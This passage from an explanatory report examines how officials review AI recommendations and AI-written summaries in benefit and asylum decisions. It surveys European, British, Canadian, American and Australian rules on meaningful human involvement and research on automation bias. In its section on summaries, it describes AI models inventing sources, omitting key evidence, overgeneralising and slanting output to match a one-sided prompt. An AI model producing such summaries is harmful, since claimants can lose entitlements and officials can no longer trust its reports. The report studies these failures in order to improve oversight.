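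This makes an office's pattern of decisions important evidence. Suppose the grant officer follows 4,190 of 4,200 recommendations over ten working days. A claimant could argue that the model's recommendation determines the result, much as a low SCHUFA score did. The office could fairly reply that a careful officer would also agree with a very good model almost every time, so the rate of agreement alone cannot settle the matter. But the office would find it hard to show that an officer with a minute for each claim reached the same conclusions independently.

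The judgment may apply less directly to an office that runs its own model. The judges stressed that OQ's case involved three parties, and the gap they feared arose because one held the information while another took the decision. That gap doesn't arise when one office does both, so a court might ask only whether the officer's involvement was a token gesture. A department that buys scores from a company is much closer to the position of the German banks.

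### Selecting people for a closer look

Article 22 also matters to offices that use a model only to choose whom to check, as the British department testing a model on Universal Credit claims does. In advice to the government, the Dutch regulator accepted that public bodies may make automated risk selections without a specific law if the selection leads to an assessment with meaningful human intervention (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). The bodies must first investigate and address the risk of discrimination, then reassess it periodically.

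The Dutch government summarised the limits of that permission in a written answer published by the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2025). Officials may use the selection to decide whether to make enquiries or gather information, but the person may face consequences only after a human has handled the case. An office that suspended payments as soon as the model selected someone would break this condition, even if an official looked at the file a week later.

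The regulator evidently had doubts about practice. In an August 2025 letter, it urged the Dutch tax authority to plan how it would check its selection tools against Article 22 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025).

### The AI Act's duties on people who oversee

The EU's AI Act classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including public authorities' use of it to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. The model in the 60-an-hour office is therefore high-risk, however carefully the officer works.

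Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. The provider must also enable them to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system, a tendency the article calls automation bias, particularly when the system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions. Article 26 requires the office that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

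Neither article requires an overseer to find a particular share of the errors. An office might argue that a training session on automation bias is enough to make its officer aware of the problem. The better argument against the office probably rests on the word "support" in Article 26, since a workload of one claim a minute undermines his training.

These duties will not apply to the uses on the Act's list until 2 December 2027. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them.

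### Whether a summarising tool escapes through the preparatory-task exemption

The supplier of Ms Moran's summarising tool might argue that the Act's high-risk duties will never apply to the tool. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies in four situations, one of which is when the system performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

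Condensing a file before someone assesses it sounds like preparatory work. The Act's explanatory recitals also support the supplier's case, because they give file handling as an example of such work and mention indexing, searching, text processing and translation. On this reading, a summary is a form of text processing, and a system that fits one of the four situations is exempt without further argument.

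But the same recital justifies exempting preparatory tasks on the ground that they have very little potential to affect the later assessment. That reasoning covers an index the caseworker uses to find the therapist's report, but not a summary she reads instead of the report. If "materially influencing the outcome" has its ordinary meaning, it describes the summary that led to Ms Moran's refusal.

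The wording of Article 14 supports the same reading. Its warning about automation bias mentions high-risk systems that provide *information*, so the legislators must have expected some tools that only inform officials to remain high-risk. The CJEU was interpreting a different law when it refused to treat a credit score as mere preparation for a decision, so its ruling does not decide the point, but the judges were worried about the same kind of evasion.

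The exemption does not apply to a listed system that profiles people, which is always high-risk. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as health or behaviour. A tool that writes "the applicant's mobility is adequate" has evaluated the applicant's health, while one that copies sentences from a medical report arguably does not evaluate anything.

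The sounder view is that an indexing or translation tool is usually exempt, but a tool whose summaries officials use in place of the file is not. The supplier assesses this first and must document its assessment if it concludes that the tool is exempt. An office buying such a tool should ask for that document and check whether it describes how caseworkers will actually use the summaries. If the supplier assumed that caseworkers would still read every file, its reasoning does not apply to Ms Moran's office.

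Even a valid exemption would remove only the AI Act's high-risk duties. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply if the human part of the decision were a token gesture.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". According to *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, by the solicitor Erskine-Fox, the new provisions, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively.

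The consequences of failing the test have also changed. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. A government office may now make many significant decisions automatically if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

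Ms Moran would have more protection than most claimants because her claim depends on health information. This is one of the GDPR's special categories of data, for which the old prohibition largely survives. The office could decide her claim automatically only if she gave explicit consent, or if the decision met a condition of substantial public interest and was either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Whether the process for a disability grant is lawful can therefore still depend on whether the review is meaningful or token.

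The most detailed account of the test is the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. According to this draft, a human reviewer should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
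- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based.

The reviewer should apply these criteria every time. The ICO considers occasional spot checks insufficient, because the decisions that nobody checks have no meaningful human involvement. If the grant officer read six files properly each hour and accepted the model's output on the other 54 without checking it, those 54 decisions would be solely automated. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement either. The ICO also expects offices to record how the person was involved, and to consider how much a decision relies on profiling, which can be too complex for a reviewer to explain or challenge.

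The ICO's example of meaningful involvement is less demanding than the list. In it, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and a manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The manager can understand all of that evidence at a glance. A score computed from sixty pages of medical history is harder to review, and the example gives little indication of how much work that review would require.

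Police forces have a parallel provision in section 50A of the Data Protection Act 2018, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). It uses the same words about human involvement, but refers to *adverse* legal effects. The ICO's draft for other organisations treats approving a benefit as being as significant as refusing one, so an office cannot justify automating its approvals on the ground that nobody will complain.

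The ICO's guidance is not settled. The consultation ran from 31 March to 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that final guidance should follow in the summer. Regulations in force since 12 May require the ICO to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which Mondaq did not expect to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account. Ministers can also make regulations declaring that particular arrangements do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

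Offices seem to need the help. In a draft impact assessment, ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Canada, the United States and Australia

The European and British rules give an office a reason to put a person in the process, because a decision with enough human involvement falls outside the rules. Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making largely avoids this problem. It covers technology that "assists or replaces" the judgment of human decision-makers, so a department cannot avoid the directive by having an officer approve each recommendation.

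Departments complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four levels based on how serious and how reversible its effects could be. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV, where effects are serious and hard or impossible to reverse. A system for refusing disability grants could plausibly reach level III, because an applicant who is refused may be unable to adapt her home for months.

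The officer who reviews 60 cases an hour would satisfy the letter of the Canadian rule if he formally makes the final decision, because the directive's impact levels determine who must decide but set no minimum time or attention. The claimant is still better off than under a law that stops applying once a person clicks to approve a decision, because the directive's other duties, such as giving notice and an explanation, apply regardless of the quality of the officer's review.

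In the United States, the rules for federal agencies depend on how much the model's output contributes to a decision. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 to agencies in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact when its output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights or access to government services. Human oversight alone does not exempt a system from this category. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems, including testing before deployment, ongoing monitoring, training for operators, human oversight and a way to appeal.

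A recommendation that an officer approves after a minute is almost certainly a principal basis for the decision. The summary in Ms Moran's case is less obvious. The office could say that it refused her on the basis of the medical evidence, and that the model only presented that evidence. But the senior official read only the summary and a draft based on it, so it is hard to name any other basis for the refusal she signed.

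Australia has no comparable general test in force. After a royal commission into Robodebt, a scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients, the government accepted that it needed a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on one from November 2024 to January 2025, but the framework is still only planned. From 10 December 2026, a narrower change to the Privacy Act will require organisations covered by the act, including federal agencies, to state in their privacy policies when a computer program uses personal information to make a significant decision, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making one. This requirement should cover the model in the 60-an-hour office.

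### Sixty approvals an hour under each regime

The results below assume that the claims need real judgment, that the officer rarely opens a file, and that refusals take effect as soon as he approves them.

| Regime | What it asks | Status | Result for the officer's office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Is the decision based solely on automated processing? | In force | Probably yes, since his review looks like a token gesture. The office needs a law that authorises the process |
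| EU, AI Act | Is the use high-risk, and can competent people oversee it? | High-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 | High-risk whatever he does. His workload would be hard to reconcile with the duty to support him |
| UK GDPR | Is there meaningful human involvement? | In force since 5 February 2026 | Probably not. Safeguards apply, and the use of health data needs a special justification |
| Canada, federal directive | Does the system assist or replace human judgment? | In force | Covered in any case. At levels III and IV he must make the final decision, which he formally does |
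| US, M-25-21 | Is the output a principal basis for a significant decision? | In force for federal agencies | Almost certainly. The minimum practices apply |
| Australia | No general test yet | Framework planned, disclosure duty from 10 December 2026 | Disclosure only, alongside the ordinary court rules on considering a case |

If each recommendation concerned a single date on a certificate and the officer looked at the certificate, a minute could be plenty, and the Dutch and British regulators would have good reason to accept his review. The Canadian and American classifications would hardly change, because they do not depend on how well he works.

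His power to reject any recommendation matters less than the office might hope. Every regime that describes the reviewer calls for that power, but none treats it as sufficient. The regulators also expect him to understand the system, see the relevant information and have a real influence on the result. He has the authority, he can open the file with one click, and a good training course might give him the competence. But he lacks the time to use any of these, and the statutes leave the question of time mostly to guidance.

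### Conditions without a measure of performance

All of these rules describe the conditions under which a reviewer should be able to correct a model, but hardly any require an office to check whether he does. Under the ICO's draft, an office should keep a record of his involvement, which could be a log showing that he opened and approved each recommendation. Canadian departments must monitor the results of their systems, and American agencies must both train and assess the people who operate high-impact AI. The American assessment comes closest to measuring a reviewer's performance. Neither government sets a minimum share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer must catch.

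The Dutch regulator's draft goes furthest in suggesting methods, including counting how often assessors reject an output and inserting false outputs to see whether assessors notice. But it presents these as optional tools and states that it is not a checklist.

There are good reasons not to write a single number into a statute. A fixed rejection quota would push officers to overturn correct recommendations, and one pass mark could hardly suit both expired certificates and fluctuating illnesses. The Dutch regulator adds that monitoring can make assessors less willing to question an algorithm openly. But these reasons do not justify assuming that review works, an assumption that the scholar Ben Green criticised after surveying oversight policies.

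European law gives an office some reason to measure what its officers do when they review recommendations. Article 5 of the GDPR, as the CJEU pointed out in SCHUFA, requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the regulation's principles. If a claimant says the officer's review was a token gesture, the office will need evidence of what the officer does in the minute he has for it. A job description that gives him the power to reject recommendations would not provide that evidence.

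## How officials respond to model recommendations

Offices rarely measure how their reviewers respond to model recommendations, but researchers have studied such responses for years. They give people a case and a model's recommendation, then record whether the recommendation changes the decision. Their results seem to contradict each other. In some studies people follow bad advice, in others they ignore good advice, and in a few the advice hardly affects their decisions.

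This is partly because the researchers observed very different people. Lay people recruited online don't have to face a claimant or protect a career. Professionals in a simulation know the work, but nobody loses a grant if they get it wrong. Officials at work decide real cases, but researchers can seldom be sure which decisions were mistaken. Many of the studies also tested statistical scores that predate the spread of language models. The technology is outdated, but public bodies still use similar scores. Almost all the studies tested recommendations, so they apply more directly to the officer who approves 60 claims an hour than to Ms Moran's caseworker, who had only a summary.

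### When the recommendation is wrong

A software fault produced some of the best evidence from real cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. From 2016 they also saw a score from 1 to 20 estimating the risk that the authorities would later remove the child from home. For part of that time, the system miscalculated some of its inputs, and the screeners unknowingly saw incorrect scores. In a 2020 paper, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen. The screeners' decisions had changed after the tool was introduced, which showed that they were taking it into account. But they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even where rejecting it required a supervisor's approval.

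The study was observational, because nobody assigned the errors at random. A wrong score also didn't always mean a wrong decision, so the study shows the direction of the effect but not what share of the errors officials caught. Still, the officials were doing their ordinary work, and they could compare the score with what they had heard from the caller and with the family's records.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. In a simulation, each person had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer. The study described the adviser as either an algorithm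 or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all the trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
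| Estimated chance of following the AI when its advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The fourth row gives the headline result, but the fifth is more useful to someone running a review. Its estimates come from a statistical model of the trials with wrong advice. They are about twice as high as the headline figures, apparently because the headline figures also count trials with correct advice. On both measures, the cadets were misled by wrong advice less than half as often.

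Kahn and colleagues think it plausible that the cadets' training explains the difference between the groups, but they accept that they cannot prove it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, although the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. The second and third rows are perhaps more encouraging. Cadets paid attention to whether the adviser had been tested, while the public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions.

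The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment, published in 2025, in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made simulated hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

This result is weak evidence of how careful they were. A discriminatory recommendation about one applicant can look ordinary, since there is usually a respectable reason to prefer another candidate. The discrimination appears only when someone compares many recommendations, which a reviewer who handles cases one at a time never does. She can, however, catch an error such as an expired certificate, because it is in the file in front of her.

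*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 lay people in the United States, recruited online, decided whether to grant parole to candidates with partly synthetic criminal histories. The "AI" advice contained no information, because it recommended granting and denying parole equally often for people who had reoffended and people who had not. Participants were right 60.2 per cent of the time on their own and 59.4 per cent of the time with the recommendations. They agreed with the AI in 58.9 per cent of cases, or 56.6 per cent when they also saw a chart of the system's supposed ethnic bias. Neither difference was statistically significant.

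Daish and colleagues measure automation bias by agreement with the advice, but that includes cases where the advice was right. Someone who ignored the advice completely would have agreed with it half the time, so, as a rough estimate, the agreement rate of 58.9 per cent suggests the advice had a modest influence.

The paper's main claim is that the charts made decisions fairer, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers measured each participant's gap in accuracy between male and female candidates, and between black and white candidates. The average gap by sex fell from 24.5 points without AI to 17.2 with it and 11.0 with the charts. But participants judged 8 cases without AI, 16 with it and 32 with the charts. A person who is right 60 per cent of the time for both sexes would show an average gap of about 27 points by chance when judging four men and four women, and about 14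 points when judging sixteen of each. The researchers report that a simulation beforehand had ruled out a problem of this kind, but their figures look very much like what chance would produce.

### Following advice that confirms a belief

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three Dutch experiments. Participants deciding about teachers' jobs saw a prediction that one teacher would perform poorly, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert.

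In the first experiment, the 605 participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second experiment, with 904 participants, repeated that result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and whether the prediction came from a human or an algorithm again made no significant difference.

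The third experiment involved 1,345 Dutch civil servants. They too showed no special deference to the algorithm, but this time the ethnic pattern did not appear. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the timing explains the difference. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud and used a discriminatory risk model to select claims for checks, so they had good reason to be alert to discrimination. If this explanation is right, the result may not last.

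Dutch police officers behaved more like the participants in the second experiment. In *‘Just like I thought’*, officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own intuitive professional judgment, and explanations made no difference to their trust. An experienced officer may well correct a faulty recommendation, but may also reject a sound one because it contradicts a prejudice. A department that buys a fair model to correct its staff's biases might therefore not succeed.

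Of the two Dutch studies, the police study measured whether the recommendation agreed with the officer's own view of the case, while the teacher experiments measured whether it agreed with a stereotype that the participant might or might not hold. An official can easily favour recommendations that match her own view without favouring those that match a stereotype, and favouring the former is often reasonable. If she has read the file properly, she has reason to doubt a recommendation that contradicts it. Her preference becomes a problem when she reads the file only after seeing a recommendation that contradicts her view.

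### What a correct score does to the decision

Even an accurate prediction can change a decision in ways nobody intended. In a 2021 study, Green and Chen, then at Harvard, asked 2,140 lay people to make simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial and about government loans for home improvements. They compared decisions made with and without a risk score.

The scores improved participants' predictions but also changed how much weight participants gave to risk. In the pretrial cases, they became more sensitive to increases in risk, which widened the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent. In the loan cases, they became more cautious generally, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3 per cent. An official deciding on a loan or a release is supposed to balance risk against other things, such as need or liberty, but the score measured only risk.

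The participants were lay people in a simulation, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a real benefits office, but the mechanism is plausible there too. A grant officer who sees a fraud score beside every claim may start to treat avoiding fraud as the main purpose of the job, even if every score is correct.

Judges in a real court reacted much less. Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person and whether to demand cash bail. The judge received a risk assessment with a recommendation in some cases but not in others. In the analysis published in 2023, which covered 1,891 cases, the assessment had little effect on average on the judge's decisions or on what the arrested people did afterwards. There were signs that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom it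 rated as risky, but these subgroup results are less certain than the overall one.

The trial tested a simple points-based assessment tool in one county, but it is one of the few in which researchers randomised advice to officials deciding real cases. Its results suggest that an office can buy a recommendation system and train people to use it without changing its decisions much.

### Rejecting good advice

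A small effect like this does not show whether the judge was right to ignore the advice. In a later analysis of the Dane County trial, Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues found that the recommendations did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the risk score or a language model would have made the decisions worse, so the judge's independence was not algorithm aversion.

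In other settings, people would have done better by following the model. In a set of experiments from 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to bet on either their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human. In an experiment published in 2019, Green and Chen asked lay people to predict whether defendants would fail to return to court or be arrested again. People who saw a risk score predicted better than those who didn't, but worse than the score alone.

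Whether a claimant benefits when an official rejects a model's recommendation depends on which of them was right, but discussions of human oversight tend to treat every rejection as a success for human judgment. Suppose a model correctly recommends granting a claim like Ms Moran's because it has counted the bad days in the therapist's report, and the officer refuses because he distrusts any computer assessment of pain. The claimant loses the grant, just as she would if he had approved a wrong recommendation to refuse it. She may also find it harder to complain, since a human being has visibly considered her case.

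The cadet study appears to show a great deal of aversion to AI advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. On this evidence, whatever made the cadets less likely to follow bad advice did not also make them more likely to accept good advice.

But the figure probably includes many people who already agreed with the AI. The researchers counted anyone who kept their first answer when the advice was correct, and people whose first answer was also correct had no reason to change it. The researchers describe keeping only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, which should have removed these people, but the number of trials doesn't fit that description. With 702 people each completing five of the easier rounds, and AI advice in four of the nine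 possible conditions, one would expect about 1,560 trials before any filtering, and the paper analyses 1,592. The researchers also warn that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The paper therefore offers better evidence about people following wrong advice than about people rejecting good advice.

### Caseworkers, courts and language models

Experiments with language models in public services have so far tested people close to the decision-maker more often than decision-makers. The American company Nava PBC built a chatbot that answers questions about the rules for public benefits and cites its sources. Researchers tested it in a randomised trial with 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles that help people with benefit claims. The caseworkers answered difficult but realistic questions about eligibility, with or without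 a suggested answer. According to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, the chatbot improved their accuracy by 40 per cent on average, with the largest gains in the hardest cases.

The participants were professional caseworkers answering hypothetical questions in a simulation. In their jobs, they advise claimants and cannot refuse their claims. The average gain in accuracy is also a poor measure of oversight, because accuracy can rise even if caseworkers copy every wrong suggestion, as long as the suggestions are right more often than the caseworkers would have been.

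There is a similar argument for using AI help in courts. An American court can order payment by default when someone sued over a debt never responds. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had done so. They found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10 per cent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum, and 32 per cent had errors that needed correcting before judgment.

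The researchers then worked with courthouse attorneys and judges to design an assistant that checks a case against the legal requirements and cites the documents behind each recommendation. Compared with having no assistance, using it reduced errors by up to 62 per cent and time by up to 34 per cent on requirements that involved a long search through documents. The gains were smaller for simpler checks. In this task, the law fixes in advance what to look for and a citation lets the user check the answer quickly, whereas deciding whether a disability prevents someone from managing stairs on most days is a less clearly defined question.

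The audit shows that people reviewing cases without AI also miss problems. In Los Angeles, courts ordered some defendants to pay debts based on papers that should have failed review.

Studies of lay people help explain why trust is a poor target for managers. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people searched for information with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Those who trusted it more were more accurate when its answer was right and less accurate when its answer was wrong. Familiarity with chatbots also reduced accuracy when the answer was wrong. Training that simply raises or lowers trust would therefore replace one kind of error with another, so staff need a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

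Trust does not reliably predict behaviour either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a real donation with a language model or another person, or not discuss it at all. Participants rated the model as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but also as more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups. Staff surveys of whether officials trust a tool therefore reveal little about how they use it.

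### Whether reliance grows with use

Most experiments last less than an hour, while an official may use the same tool for years. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that this difference matters greatly. He summarises his own research, in which people over time came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors.

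This would be a serious problem for any office that tests its reviewers in the first month and then stops. But Spatola's article is an opinion piece and gives no numbers for the size of the effect or the length of exposure, so it is best read as a well-informed warning that a department should check against how its own staff behave.

Older research on automation gives some independent support. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has approved hundreds of correct outputs has reasonably learned that checking rarely finds an error.

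A more accurate model can be safer for claimants even if its reviewers catch fewer of its errors. Suppose one model is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and its reviewers catch half of the errors, so the office issues ten wrong decisions. A better model is wrong in two cases out of 100 and its reviewers catch neither, so the office issues two. The office should not describe the second model's reviewers as the safeguard, because they contribute nothing. The safety comes from the model's accuracy and will disappear if the model gets worse.

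People can also learn to be more careful if they find out when they were wrong. In experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), American undergraduates and adults recruited online discussed questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. When participants received feedback, they learned to adjust their reliance to the quality of the model's advice. The participants were lay people who were not paid for accuracy, and the researchers measured their beliefs immediately after the conversations.

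Officials seldom get such feedback. If Ms Moran's caseworker wrongly recommends a refusal, she might learn of the mistake many months later, but only if Ms Moran appeals and wins and somebody tells the caseworker. If Ms Moran doesn't appeal, the caseworker will probably count the summary as another good one. This repeated use without feedback is much closer to the situation that worries Spatola.

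Officials may use a tool less over time. Digital Government Hub reports that in a 14-week pilot of the Los Angeles chatbot under real conditions, caseworkers tended to use it less as the pilot went on. But they were free to stop consulting it, so their declining use is not evidence that people stay alert when they must use a tool, like the officer who approves 60 claims an hour with a recommendation on his screen.

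### Why the findings conflict

Expertise and motivation explain some of the disagreement. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed studies of AI systems that help people analyse data. They count nine that found automation bias and four that did not, although their breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. Five of the studies that found the bias recruited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earn money by finishing small online tasks quickly. Two tested experts on tasks unlike their own work. The other three tested experts on familiar tasks and found much weaker evidence. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on familiar tasks.

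Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had no incentive to check the advice, so caseworkers may not behave like people paid a few dollars to guess whether a stranger will reoffend. But the review rests on a handful of studies, and most of those that found automation bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than establishing a present fact and may itself increase reliance. The Joint Research Centre's result also shows that professional experience does little to protect against an error that can't be detected from any single case.

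An official has more reason than an online worker to care about the outcome, but she may also have more reason to agree with the model, as the Polish employment advisers did. Experts in a laboratory have no supervisor or queue, so those in the review were probably showing what they could do under good conditions. Their results may overestimate how well they do when handling sixty files an hour.

Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on AI when a case is neither clearly strong nor clearly weak, or when the evidence points in different directions. A person who can climb the stairs on some days but not others presents such a case. An office that tested its reviewers mainly on obvious grants and refusals would therefore underestimate how much they rely on AI.

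Some of the conflict between these studies arises because they made different comparisons. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm with a human expert and found no special deference to the algorithm, but people may still defer too much to both. An official who accepted a bad recommendation as readily from a model as from a colleague would show no special deference in their study, but she would still show automation bias if the file contradicted the recommendation. The Dane County trial compared advice with no advice, so it measured the advice's influence, whether good or bad. Researchers can measure failures to catch errors only when they know which advice was wrong.

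The most practical difference between these cases is whether the person had information independent of the model. The screeners in Allegheny County had heard the caller before they judged the score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's participants saw evidence that contradicted the prediction on the same page. In the harder rounds of the aircraft task, the researchers completely hid one of the three features, and excluded those rounds from their analysis of automation bias because nobody could have checked the advice. Ms Moran's caseworker was in much the same position while she read only the summary.

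## Checking an AI-written summary or briefing

To check the summary without reading all sixty pages of the file, Ms Moran's caseworker needs to know which errors she can spot in the summary itself, which she can find only by checking the file, and which pages to open.

### How a summary can mislead

Ms Moran's invented file can illustrate the common errors.

| Error | Example | Where a reader can find it |
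| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented fact or source | The summary cites a hospital scan, but nobody ever scanned her | In the file, which contains no scan |
| Wrong attribution | A doctor notes that Ms Moran hopes to manage without help, and the summary presents this as the doctor's opinion | In the doctor's letter |
| Omission | The summary leaves out the four or five days a week when she cannot climb the stairs | In the therapist's report |
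| Overgeneralisation | "She can climb stairs", when she did so once | In the report, though the wording may raise suspicion |
| Slanted emphasis | Five lines describe the successful climb and half a line mentions the bad days | In the file, by comparing how much space each takes up there |
| Agreement with the prompt | Someone asks the model why the claim should fail, and it lists only reasons to refuse | In the prompt, then in the file |

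A careful reader can find some problems without opening the file, such as contradictory dates or an unattributed opinion. Words such as "can" and "always" are worth checking because the model may have turned one observation into a general rule. But the caseworker would still have to open the therapist's report to learn whether "she can climb stairs" summarizes it fairly.

An invented source is easier to expose because anyone can look for it and find nothing. An English police force, for example, cited a football match that never took place. Omissions are the hardest to find, and they can make a decision unlawful if the official was required to consider the missing information.

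A reader has to see a model's instructions to tell whether it has gone along with them. The prompt "Summarise the evidence that the applicant can manage stairs" invites a one-sided summary that may look just like a neutral one. Outsiders cannot check the British Home Office's asylum summaries in this way, because the department has refused to disclose the prompt, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns against the tool.

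Overgeneralisation is the most systematically studied fault in AI summaries. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. The models' summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation as summaries written by people, and most models still overgeneralised when asked for accuracy. A typical change was from the past tense to the present, which turned a finding that a treatment worked in one trial into a claim that it works in general. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the rates are out of date, but a summary can make the same kind of change by turning "she climbed" into "she can climb".

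Newer models may be making fewer outright errors while still leaving things out. Illingworth, a newsletter writer, reported in October 2026 that when he tested four chatbots on health questions, the errors had gone but the omissions remained. One test of chatbot answers is slight evidence about summaries of case files. But if the pattern holds, officials who look mainly for false statements will find fewer and fewer problems, even when the summaries still have gaps.

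People who already know a case are well placed to notice when its summary is wrong. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who work with or on AI in British public services. One described a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that it "called out something completely different". The participant said the client might not have received the right care plan if the social worker had not read the output. The account is second-hand and does not include details of the error.

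### The Home Office's asylum summaries

Early government tests compared models with people at summarising. In early 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates companies and financial markets, had its staff and Llama 2, a model from 2023, summarise five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who did not know that a model had written some of the summaries gave the staff 81 per cent of the available points and the model 47 per cent. They thought that using the model could create more work than it saved, because its summaries would need checking. The model is long obsolete, so the scores are out of date, but the blind design is still worth copying.

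The British Home Office instead tested whether AI summaries helped the officials who decide asylum claims. Transcripts of asylum interviews can exceed 50 pages. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots in 2024. In the first, 60 officials used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, the numbers were 45 and 15. The officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

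Officials with a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a reduction of 32 per cent. That implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The officials logged their own times, and the department chose the two offices because they were available.

Technical specialists read every summary before any official saw it. They removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The department later examined a sample of decisions and found similar quality in both groups, but the officials had used only summaries that the specialists had passed. The pilot therefore provides little evidence of what officials do with a bad summary.

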